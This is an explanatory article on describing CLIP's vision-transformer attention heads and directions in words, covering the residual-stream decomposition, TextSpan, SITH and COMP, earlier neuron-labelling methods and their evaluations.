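# Describing CLIP's attention heads and image features with language and vision-language models

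## CLIP, its attention heads and what it means to describe them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a neural network that turns pictures and sentences into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. OpenAI released the first version in 2021, and other groups have since trained their own. As with most large neural networks, nobody designed its inner workings. Training adjusted hundreds of millions of numerical weights until the network produced the right outputs, and its parts have no labels describing their functions.

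Some parts of CLIP are fairly easy to interpret. Many of its attention heads, which gather information from different places in an image, respond mainly to one property, such as colour, shape or where the photo was taken. Describing them by hand is slow because a mid-sized CLIP has hundreds of heads and close to a hundred thousand smaller units. Researchers therefore use language models, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to write much of the description.

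Describing attention heads in words has practical uses. A model may rely on a spurious cue, a property that goes with the right answer in the data but isn't the reason for it, such as the water behind a duck. Someone who knows from these descriptions which heads encode the background can switch them off.

### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, a multiplication by a learned matrix, which brings its output to a fixed number of dimensions. Image vectors and text vectors therefore sit in the same space, the joint space, and cosine similarity measures how close they are:

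sim(v, w) = ⟨v, w⟩ / (‖v‖ · ‖w‖)

Here v is the image vector, w is the text vector, ⟨v, w⟩ is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP is trained on batches of N image-text pairs. Each batch allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which only N are real. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues set N at 32,768, so the model has to match each image to its own caption among more than thirty thousand. Training uses no fixed list of object categories, so the model can learn any feature that helps to tell one caption from another, including colours, places, drawing styles and lettering. This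 is probably why CLIP has attention heads for such features.

The trained model can sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a heron", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

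CLIP's classification accuracy depends on the wording of the text prompt. A bare class name can be ambiguous, such as "crane", which names both a bird and a machine that appear in ImageNet. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. When the text encoder is used to name CLIP's own parts, the results are also sensitive to wording.

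### Patches, layers and heads

The image encoder comes in several designs, and most research on heads concerns the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pieces of images instead of words. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It then places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts out the same for every image. It picks up information as it passes through the network, and its final state represents the whole image.

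In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' vision transformer (ViT), the Base size has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the Large size has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and the Huge size has 32 layers with 16 heads each. The name ViT-L-14 means the Large size with patches 14 pixels wide. This model divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and adds a class token, which makes 257 tokens, each a vector of 1,024 numbers.

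Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network of units called neurons that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads work in parallel inside an attention layer. For the class token, a head computes one weight per token, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's vector by its own value-output matrix, then takes the weighted sum of the results. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to distinguish the roles of the weights and the matrix. The attention weights determine where information moves, for instance from a patch containing an apple to the class token, while the value-output matrix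 determines which information moves, for instance redness.

CLIP discards the final patch vectors and keeps only the class token's, so any image information in its output must have passed through an attention head.

### How the image vector splits into a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, built on the fact that layers only ever add. Take ViT-L and follow the class token. It starts as x₀. The first attention layer adds a₁ and the first MLP layer adds m₁, so that the total after one layer is x₀ + a₁ + m₁. After 24 layers the total has 49 terms. The projection matrix P then carries it into the joint space, and because multiplying by a matrix is linear, P times a sum equals the sum of P times each term:

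v = Px₀ + (Pa₁ + Pa₂ + … + Pa₂₄) + (Pm₁ + Pm₂ + … + Pm₂₄)

Each term is one layer's *direct contribution*, which is the part of the final image vector that the layer itself adds, excluding its effect on later layers.

An attention layer's term splits further. Ordinary implementations join the outputs of the 16 heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. They are not, as Gentile and colleagues show by cutting the output matrix into 16 blocks, one per head. Multiplying the joined vector by the whole matrix gives exactly the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding up. Inside a head there is a further sum, over tokens. The direct contribution c of a single head is therefore

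c = α₀PWz₀ + α₁PWz₁ + … + α_N PWz_N

where zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer (token 0 is the class token, the rest are the N patches), αᵢ is the weight that the head gives to that token on behalf of the class token, and W is the head's value-output matrix.

Each product in this line belongs to one patch, one head and one layer. ViT-L has nearly 99,000 of them per image. Summing them over patches gives a head's contribution, and summing them over heads and layers gives a patch's contribution. The patch contributions form a map of which regions increase the image's similarity to a given sentence.

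The vector c has as many entries as the finished image vector (768 in ViT-L) and is in the same joint space, so a researcher can take its inner product with the vector of any sentence. Inner products distribute over sums, so the inner product of the whole image with "A photo of a heron" is the sum of the inner products of all the separate contributions with that sentence. A head's term in that sum measures how far the head pushed the image towards the sentence or away from it.

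This does not guarantee that words can describe the head's vector well. Training compared only the total with captions, so whether individual summands match sentences has to be checked. The modality gap is also a known obstacle. In models like CLIP, image vectors and text vectors gather in two separate regions of the joint space, so even a perfect caption lies some distance from its image. Gentile and colleagues compensate by subtracting the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors before comparing them.

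Layer normalisation complicates the algebra a little. It shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. CLIP applies it to the input of every attention and MLP layer and once more just before the projection P. The sum still holds with the input normalisations because it only adds up layer outputs; zᵢ in the formula becomes its normalised version. For the final normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and spread for the given image. With these fixed, normalisation reduces to a multiplication and a subtraction. They merge the multiplication into P and divide the subtracted constant equally among the attention terms. The sum stays exact for that image, although the scale depends on all the layers together.

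### Which layers matter

The contributions may differ in size. To compare them, Gandelsman and colleagues used ablation, which means replacing a component's output and measuring what is lost. They chose mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset, here the ImageNet validation images, rather than zero-ablation, which replaces it with zero. Mean-ablation keeps what a component adds to every image and removes only the part that depends on the image. They tested OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

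Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages at once reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L-14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in the larger ViT-H-14. The smaller ViT-B-16 lost the most, falling from 70.22% to 67.04%.

They then averaged out the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell steeply. The class token's attention to itself also had little effect. With that and all the MLP layers averaged out, ViT-L still scored 73.87%. So nearly all of the direct effect comes from the late attention layers gathering information from patches. In ViT-L, the last four layers have 4 × 16 = 64 heads, few enough for a person to read a list of descriptions for each.

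The experiment removes a component only from the final sum, so later layers still receive and use its true output. The MLP layers and the first twenty attention layers may therefore still contribute through the layers after them. The experiment also measures only ImageNet accuracy, and a component that matters for reading signs or judging mood could be removed without lowering it.

### What the direct contributions leave out

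Gandelsman and colleagues list the neglect of indirect effects as a limitation of their study. An early layer may detect an edge that helps a middle layer detect a beak, which in turn helps a late head identify a bird, but the sum of direct contributions includes only the last step. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measures some of these indirect effects in OpenAI's ViT-B-32, following the path from a single MLP neuron through the later attention heads to the output. Neurons do affect the output along this path, especially those in moderately late layers, though each has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. MLP layers whose direct contributions look negligible therefore still influence the output through the attention heads.

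The other limit is that vectors from early heads may not be aligned with the joint space. The formula yields a joint-space vector for a head in any layer, but later layers may turn an early head's content into quite different directions. Comparing an early vector with sentences could therefore produce descriptions that seem clear but are meaningless. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph took an ordinary twelve-layer vision transformer, trained on ImageNet classes without captions, and fed its intermediate vectors straight into the final classification step. For a photograph of a cat, the prediction first became an animal just before block 9, when it was a dog, and changed to a cat one block later. This is one picture in a different kind of model, so it doesn't show which of CLIP's layers are late enough, but it gives a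 second reason to stay with the late ones.

Even among those, the head may be the wrong size of unit to describe. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that the outputs of different heads in the last fifth of the layers are roughly uncorrelated. This supports describing heads separately, since the descriptions would not just repeat each other. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), which studies CLIP models with an older type of image encoder, argues that there are few heads compared with the concepts CLIP learns, so each head must encode several. This is possible in ViT-L, where each head can write in 64 independent directions. Gentile and colleagues describe those directions one at a time, which turns 64 heads into 4,096 items.

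Sparse autoencoders offer another way to get smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations (its internal numbers) from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a *feature*. Features are well suited to steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. However, Gentile and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different sets of features.

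### Descriptions, roles and hypotheses

Researchers often call a head a "colour head" or a "counting head", but they use these labels for claims of very different strength.

A *description* is a piece of text that a method assigns to a component. Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan, an algorithm that picks sentences from a description pool, a list of candidates prepared beforehand. It picks the sentences whose directions explain most of the variation in a head's output. For head 1 of layer 22 in ViT-L (counting from zero), the first three descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval".

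A *role* is the single property that a head's descriptions have in common, in this case shape. People, not the algorithm, assigned that label after reading the list. Some lists are hard to label, such as the one for head 3 of layer 20, whose top five descriptions include Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze.

A *hypothesis* is a statement of what makes a component respond, in a form that new images can refute. For example, "Head 1 of layer 22 responds to geometrical outlines whatever their colour" can be tested with drawings of red and blue triangles.

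The descriptions of the head assigned the role "counting" include "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 10". The first suggests that the head responds to how many things are in the picture, and the second that it responds to printed numerals. The descriptions alone don't show which is right. The role also doesn't imply that the model counts well, as Radford and colleagues found OpenAI's CLIP quite weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes.

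### Machine-written descriptions before the work on heads

Methods for automatically labeling the parts of a vision model existed before CLIP. Network Dissection, from 2017, needed a dataset in which people had marked every pixel with the concepts it belonged to. It compared the regions where a neuron fired most strongly with the regions marked with a concept, such as "grass" or "wheel", and gave the neuron that label if the overlap was large enough. It could only assign concepts that were already labeled in the dataset.

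MILAN removed the fixed list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, represented each neuron by its top-activating images, the 15 to which it responded most strongly, with the active regions marked. They showed such sets for 20,000 neurons from seven models to three people each and asked what the regions had in common. On the 60,000 answers they trained a captioning model, which then wrote descriptions for new neurons. The search looks for a sentence d that scores high on

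log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

where E is the set of image regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, p(d) is the probability that a person would say d of any neuron at all, and λ is a constant, 0.2 in their experiments. The second term penalises sentences that fit everything. On neurons from a network absent from its training data, MILAN agreed with the human answers better than Network Dissection did (0.38 against 0.24 in one case, on a score that compares wording), which still leaves a good deal of disagreement. It took brass instruments for noodle dishes, fell back on phrases like "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings of the marked region.

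*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels a network's neurons without human annotation. It runs a large set of images through the network and records how strongly each neuron responds to each image. Separately, CLIP scores every image against every entry in a list of concepts, typically the 20,000 most common English words. Each neuron is given the concept whose scores across the images most closely match its responses. In the last layer of a classifier, where the correct label is the class name, the method labelled 58% of neurons exactly right when it chose from Network Dissection's list of concepts, against 44% for Network Dissection. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the labels were a good match 65.5% of the time. Because the method relies on CLIP's scores, it will produce bad labels for concepts that CLIP recognises badly, however clearly a neuron responds to them.

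For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The terms *subject model*, for the model under study, and *explainer model*, for the model that writes the explanations, come from this work. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer receives a text with the neuron's activation at each word and returns a short account of what the neuron fires on.

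The project covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, which meant that they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity according to GPT-4's scoring. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that even a high-scoring explanation might describe only a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an outside evaluation, tested whether neurons fired on all and only the inputs that an explanation covered, and whether intervening on those neurons had the effects that the explanation implied. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

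This history produced two families of methods. The first uses CLIP's encoders to compare a component with a list of texts in the joint space and returns the best match. TextSpan and CLIP-Dissect both belong to this family, though TextSpan compares directions and CLIP-Dissect compares patterns over many images. Matching is quick and repeatable, but if the list lacks the right entry, the method still returns the nearest wrong one. The second family captions the images that activate a component, as MILAN did and as general vision-language models now do. A captioner can write a sentence that nobody thought of in advance, but it can also focus on whatever is most conspicuous in the images. In addition, 15 top-activating images are weak evidence of how the component behaves on the rest.

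Captioning applies to a wider range of models because it needs only a component and some images. It can be used even on models whose internal vectors have no matching text encoder, such as diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt.

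## Describing a head by matching it to text

Captioning works on almost any network, but CLIP allows a more direct comparison. A head's direct contribution is already a vector in the joint space, so a researcher can compare it with the vectors of candidate sentences and keep those that match. The match should be based on how the head's output changes from one image to the next rather than on its average output, which the head adds to every image alike.

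### TextSpan, step by step

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues built for this purpose, scores sentences by variance. It handles one head at a time:

1. Run K images through the model and record the head's direct contribution to each. These vectors are the rows of a matrix C, with 768 columns in ViT-L.
2. Encode the M sentences of the description pool with CLIP's text encoder. Project each sentence vector onto the span of the head's outputs, which means keeping only the part of it that some combination of those outputs can reproduce.
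3. Take the inner product of every sentence with every output. Each sentence now has K numbers, one per image. Choose the sentence whose numbers have the highest variance.
4. Remove the chosen direction r from every output c, by replacing c with c − (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r. Remove it from all the candidate sentences in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m sentences.

The aim is a set T of m sentences that makes the explained variance as large as possible:

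V(T) = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Proj_T(cₖ − c_avg)‖²

Here cₖ is the head's output for image k, c_avg is the average output, and Proj_T keeps the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the chosen sentences.

The projection in step 2 matters in step 4. Without it, the algorithm would subtract a vector that points partly outside the space spanned by the head's outputs, and would leave behind variation it should have removed. The projection doesn't change any inner product in the first round, because the discarded part of each sentence's vector is at right angles to every output.

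The procedure resembles principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA can choose any direction and has an exact solution, but its directions have no labels. TextSpan can choose only the directions of sentences in the pool, so it never explains more variance than PCA does with the same number of directions, and no formula gives the best set. There are more than 10¹³⁰ ways to pick 60 sentences from a pool of 3,498, so TextSpan searches greedily, taking the best sentence in each round and never revisiting earlier choices.

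*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) classifies TextSpan as a matching pursuit algorithm. Engineers have used these algorithms since the 1990s to approximate a signal with a few entries from a dictionary. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a classic example, approximates a single vector, whereas TextSpan works on all of a head's outputs at once.

### A toy example

Suppose a head writes in only two dimensions and its outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Their average is zero and their total variance is 10. The pool has three texts.

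| Text | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| "red ball" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |

The inner products of "red ball" with the four outputs are 3, −1.8, 1.8 and −3, which have a variance of 6.12. Those of "red" are 3, −3, 3 and −3, which have a variance of 9, so the method picks "red" first. It accounts for 90% of the total variance. Removing its direction leaves the outputs (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and the method picks "round" second.

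The remaining part of the "red ball" vector points in the same direction as "round", so either text would account for the last 10%. TextSpan picks "round" because its vector is longer. TextSpan doesn't rescale the candidates after projecting them, so it is less likely to pick a sentence that mostly repeats an earlier one. A lower-ranked description therefore represents only what it adds to the descriptions above it.

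Variance also ignores sign. Two of the four images score strongly negative on "red", and they count as much as the other two. A description therefore names an axis along which the head may push some images towards the sentence and others away from it.

Without "red" in the pool, the first choice becomes "red ball", which explains 61% of the variance, and the second is "round". Together they again explain all of the variance, because any two different directions span a plane. But someone reading the list would now think that the head responds to balls.

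### A pool written by ChatGPT

The result therefore depends on who wrote the sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues used GPT-3.5, through ChatGPT, to write most of them. Their prompt asked for short image characteristics, one at a time and as general as possible, that together would fit almost any image. It included six examples, such as "Warm indoor scene" and "A photo that presents anger". They then manually prompted the model for more examples of specific patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. The final pool has 3,498 sentences.

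The second round of sentences was sensible, since a pool with three colours can't describe a head that distinguishes ten, but it also biases the results. A head that writes along letter directions can fill its top five places with letters only if the pool has at least five sentences about letters. If the pool had only one, the same head would get that sentence and four about other things, and a reader might well call its role unclear. The extra sentences can't create variation that isn't in the head, but they make a coherent list more likely for properties the researchers had already noticed and a muddled list more likely for the rest. The number of heads with a clear role therefore depends partly on the pool.

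The published lists contain a small sign of this. Two of the sample phrases the researchers wrote for the prompt, "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones", appear word for word among the top descriptions of two heads.

### How much the descriptions preserve

To test whether the chosen sentences capture what the heads do, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L with its projection onto that head's sentences. They also replaced the outputs of the MLP layers and the earlier attention layers with their averages. With 60 sentences per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the original model. Averaging the MLP layers alone accounts for about one point of that loss.

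They ran the same test with a pool of the 3,498 most common English words and a pool of 3,498 random vectors not derived from text. ChatGPT's sentences gave higher accuracy than either at every size from 10 to 60 descriptions per head. For a fourth pool, they asked ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class that did not name the class, which yielded 28,767 distinct sentences. This pool gave the highest accuracy when each head had only a few descriptions, but most of its advantage was gone at 60. The test also favored this pool because it used the same classes that ChatGPT had described.

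The 72.77% is weaker evidence that the sentences' meanings matter than it seems. A head in ViT-L can write in only 64 independent directions, so 60 different sentences cover nearly all of its output space whatever they mean, much as "red ball" and "round" covered the plane. Comparisons with fewer descriptions per head are better evidence because the choice of sentence matters there. With ten descriptions per head, real sentences beat random vectors, which suggests that the heads' main axes lie close to things people put into words, but doesn't show that any particular sentence is the right name for its axis.

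### What the lists look like

For some heads, the descriptions in the list are very similar. The table gives the content of the top five descriptions for six heads in ViT-L, and the role Gandelsman and colleagues assigned to each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Head | Role | Top five descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | charcoal grey; sepia; white backdrop; high-contrast black and white; red |
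| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | six subjects; four people; the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval; rectangle; sphere |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | V; F; D; T; X |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geo-locations | Arizona; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Locations | city park; home interior; subway station; street scene; boating lake |

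The last two rows show that a one-word role can mislead. Both heads deal with place, but one separates parts of the world and the other separates kinds of setting, so given a photograph of a Seoul subway station, the first would respond to the city and the second to the station. The colour head's list is mostly greys, sepia and black and white, which may mean that its main axis runs from colourless to colourful pictures. Three other heads in layers 21 and 22 also have lists made up almost entirely of colours and tones, one of them with blue, purple, pink and orange near the top. Several heads can therefore share a role without doing the same job.

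*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* cites a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues that also found letter-reading heads in the late layers. The study linked a head's specialisation to the geometry of its outputs.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the lists with images in two ways. First, they retrieved the images whose head output was most similar to a description. For three randomly chosen heads, the images fitted the top descriptions in most cases. Second, they split a head's contribution by image patch to see which regions pushed towards a given sentence. For one geo-location head and one photograph, the strongest sentence placed the image in Paris, and the patches responsible were those showing the Eiffel Tower. Both checks were done by eye on a handful of examples, but the second is fairly demanding, since a wrong description would be unlikely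 to highlight the right part of the image.

### Heads without a clear role

Many lists have no common theme. The top five descriptions for head 9 of layer 22 are about food, soap bubbles, a music performance, an embrace and futuristic technology. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The head may not correspond to a coherent property, the pool may lack a description of the property the head encodes, or several heads may work together and make sense only when their outputs are examined jointly.

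Another possibility is that the head encodes several clear properties at once. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* takes this view of heads in CLIP's older image encoders. A list drawn from such a head would jump from one subject to another even if every entry were correct.

TextSpan's output doesn't distinguish these cases, because in all of them it returns only the sentences with the highest variance. Distinguishing them requires either using a different pool of sentences or describing a unit smaller than the head, and a method from 2026 does both.

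### SITH: reading the weights instead of the outputs

TextSpan's results also depend on the images used, because it looks for what varies across them. If few of the images contain printed words, the output of a head that reads letters will hardly vary along letter directions. Gentile and colleagues avoid this problem with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which analyzes the model's weights without running any images through the heads.

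SITH starts from the value-output matrix W, which determines what information a head passes on. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation that breaks any matrix into a sum of simple one-directional steps. For a token vector z, the result is

Wz = σ₁⟨u₁, z⟩v₁ + σ₂⟨u₂, z⟩v₂ + … + σ₆₄⟨u₆₄, z⟩v₆₄

In the first term, the inner product ⟨u₁, z⟩ measures how much of the direction u₁ is present in the token, and the head writes that amount along v₁, scaled by the singular value σ₁. The other terms work the same way, in decreasing order of strength. There are 64 terms because a head in ViT-L reduces the token's 1,024 numbers to 64.

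SITH mainly describes the writing directions v, since these go into the final image vector. It maps each one into the joint space with CLIP's own final projection and then looks for words that match it. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free. This is nearly right, because describing a head doesn't require running images through it, but the average image vector they subtract to correct for the modality gap comes from CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned web images.

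The decomposition shows what a head can write, but how much it writes on real photographs depends on its attention weights and on how often tokens contain the matching reading direction. A direction with a large singular value could be one that ordinary pictures seldom trigger.

When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors within the plane they span, though the plane itself is stable. A separate description of each vector is then somewhat arbitrary, even if it sounds sensible.

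### COMP: a few concepts that belong together

Naming a direction after its nearest concept works badly when the concept pool has no exact match. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents a red apple. If the pool contains "red" and "apple" but not "red apple", the nearest-concept method returns only one of the two. Gentile and colleagues therefore write each direction as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative weights.

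Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit does this already. It picks the concept closest to the target direction, fits its weight, computes what is left over (the residual), picks the concept closest to the residual, refits all the weights together, and so on. Its weakness is that the residual can resemble almost anything, so the later picks are often unrelated to the earlier ones. COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit) changes the rule for picking. In the paper's pseudocode, a candidate concept γ gets the score

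score(γ) = ⟨r, γ⟩ + λ · (1/|S|) · Σₛ ⟨γ, s⟩

where r is the residual, S is the set of concepts chosen so far, |S| is their number, the sum runs over every s in S, and λ sets how much coherence counts. The second term is the candidate's average similarity to the concepts already on the list. In the first round the list is empty and only the first term applies.

Take λ = 0.3, the value behind most of the published examples, and suppose that "scarlet" is already on the list. "Telephone" has an inner product of 0.30 with the residual and a similarity of 0.10 to "scarlet", while "crimson" has 0.25 and 0.50. Ordinary matching pursuit would take "telephone". COMP gives it 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33, gives "crimson" 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and takes "crimson". (The figures are invented, but the real list for the strongest direction of head 8 in layer 23 contains "pink red", "scarlet reds" and, as it happens,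 "red telephone".)

The pool is ConceptNet 5.5, a public database of general knowledge with about 1.35 million entries in many languages. Gentile and colleagues compared it with TextSpan's 3,498 sentences, a list of 15,000 frequent words and phrases, and WordNet, a dictionary-like database of 153,000 entries. ConceptNet gave the most accurate reconstructions with every method and list length tested. It also includes violent and sexual terms, which the two smallest pools leave out. These terms are needed to describe CLIP's directions for such content.

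Because both methods ran on the same kind of OpenCLIP ViT-L model, their results for a given head can stand side by side.

| Head | TextSpan's top five, shortened | Concepts that SITH gives for one direction in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 4 | a pair; five subjects; a trio; an adult; seven people | "two girls", "comedy duos", "two credit cards" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul | "ocean beach", "surf culture", "catalina island" |
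| Layer 22, head 7 | winter; spring; autumn; summer; a posed shot | "late december", "winterwear", "winter buds" |
| Layer 23, head 11 | the letters N and J; serendipity; a fin; an unusual angle | letter strings such as "dbcs" |

In the first three rows, SITH splits up a role that TextSpan had already found. For example, it finds a direction for twos within a head for group size, and one for winter within a head for seasons. In the fourth row, TextSpan describes the head with two letters and three unrelated phrases, whereas SITH describes each of the head's five strongest directions with letters. The images closest to those directions have watermarks containing those letters. The second of Gandelsman and colleagues' explanations, a gap in the pool, may be part of the reason for TextSpan's mixed list for this head, since their pool has single letters but no letter combinations.

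Because ConceptNet is so large, it can produce odd descriptions. In one head of the larger ViT-H, the top concept for a direction for green and purple is "lakers and celtics", two basketball teams that play in those colours. The description is right in a way, but it only makes sense to readers who know the teams' colours.

SVD determines each pair of directions only up to a change of sign, so v and −v are equally valid. Because COMP doesn't allow negative weights, its sum of concepts describes only one end of that axis, and the other end needs a separate description.

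### Fidelity against coherence

A good description has to match the direction, and its words have to make sense together. Gentile and colleagues measured the first property, which they call fidelity, by the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one rebuilt from the description's concepts. For the second, they had the language model GPT-5-mini rate each list of concepts from 1 to 5 for how clearly it pointed to a single theme. They compared three ways of choosing the concepts, using lists of 5 to 50.

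Taking the nearest concepts gave very coherent lists but poor reconstructions. Longer lists hardly helped, because more synonyms for a word such as "red" add nothing new. Ordinary matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well, but its lists were disjointed even with five concepts. COMP fell between the two in both coherence and reconstruction quality. No method reconstructed all the directions perfectly, even with 50 concepts.

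They also replaced the last layer's writing directions with the rebuilt versions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. The loss in accuracy was negligible, so whatever the concepts miss seems to matter little for classifying photographs, at least in that layer. Fidelity was lower in layers 20 to 22. The directions there may encode simpler visual features for which ConceptNet has few words, and CLIP's final projection may suit them less well because it normally receives the output of the last layer.

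COMP selects for coherence, so a high coherence rating partly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. A coherent description can also be inaccurate. If a direction mixes two unrelated things, an accurate description will be incoherent, and a larger λ will tend to replace terms for the second thing with more synonyms for the first. A reader who suspects this can rerun the direction with λ set to zero and see what else appears.

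### Matching the descriptions to images

Gentile and colleagues also tested whether SITH's descriptions fit images. For each direction, they retrieved the most similar CC12M images and showed a vision-language model a collage of four, along with the list of concepts. The model gave 2 for an identifiable relation, 1 for a weak one and 0 for none. SITH scored consistently high across the last four layers, and highest in the last. They ran the same test on TextSpan, once with its own pool and once with ConceptNet. They conclude from TextSpan's scores that its descriptions are coarser and don't capture everything a head does.

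Running TextSpan with ConceptNet was fair because it separates the effect of the method from that of the pool. The comparison still favours SITH, which describes one direction out of 64 rather than a whole head. The four best images for a direction are likely to look more alike than the four best for a head, which makes them easier to match with any short list. The marking was also generous. The model could accept symbolic and metaphorical links, was told to "be imaginative", and could give full marks when two of the four images shared a listed concept. This test can catch a plainly wrong description, but it is less suited to telling a precise one from a vague one.

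### Comparing models and tracking fine-tuning

Working from weights makes it easy to inspect several models. Gentile and colleagues found heads devoted to colours in ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, and heads devoted to locations in ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and MobileCLIP, which has a different design and training recipe. They suggest that such specialisation is universal among models trained like CLIP, but a few hand-picked heads in four models are not enough to establish this.

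SITH can also describe what a model learns from extra training on a narrow task. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers on pictures of flowers, pets or birds, subtracted the old value-output matrices from the new ones, and decomposed the difference. Fine-tuning barely changed the original directions, but the directions of the difference mostly matched the new subject. For example, training on flowers produced concepts such as "alpine flowers", and training on pets produced "english bulldog". TextSpan would need to compare outputs from before and after training to find these changes, and its answer would again depend on the images.

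They also used the descriptions to adjust the model, strengthening the singular values whose concepts related to a task and weakening the rest. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5%, while random changes gave 76.4%. The gain is small, but it required no training and would be hard to explain if the descriptions were unrelated to what the directions do.

### Vision models without a text encoder

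TextSpan and SITH both need a text encoder that shares a space with the image encoder, and most vision models don't have one. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) used CLIP's text encoder. They studied five models, including DeiT, which was trained to classify ImageNet images, and DINO, which was trained on the same images without labels.

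Their first step splits the model's final image vector z into the direct contributions c₁, c₂, … of its attention heads and MLP layers. Since architectures differ in how they cut up and merge image patches, the program works backwards through the recorded computation and splits every linear operation it meets, stopping at the first non-linear one. The second step, called CompAlign, learns one linear map fᵢ for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to the vector that CLIP produces for the same image. Training minimises

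average of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP)] + λ · Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

and needs pictures but no labels. The first part pulls the sum towards CLIP's vector. The second penalises any map that isn't orthogonal, which means any map that does more than rotate or reflect.

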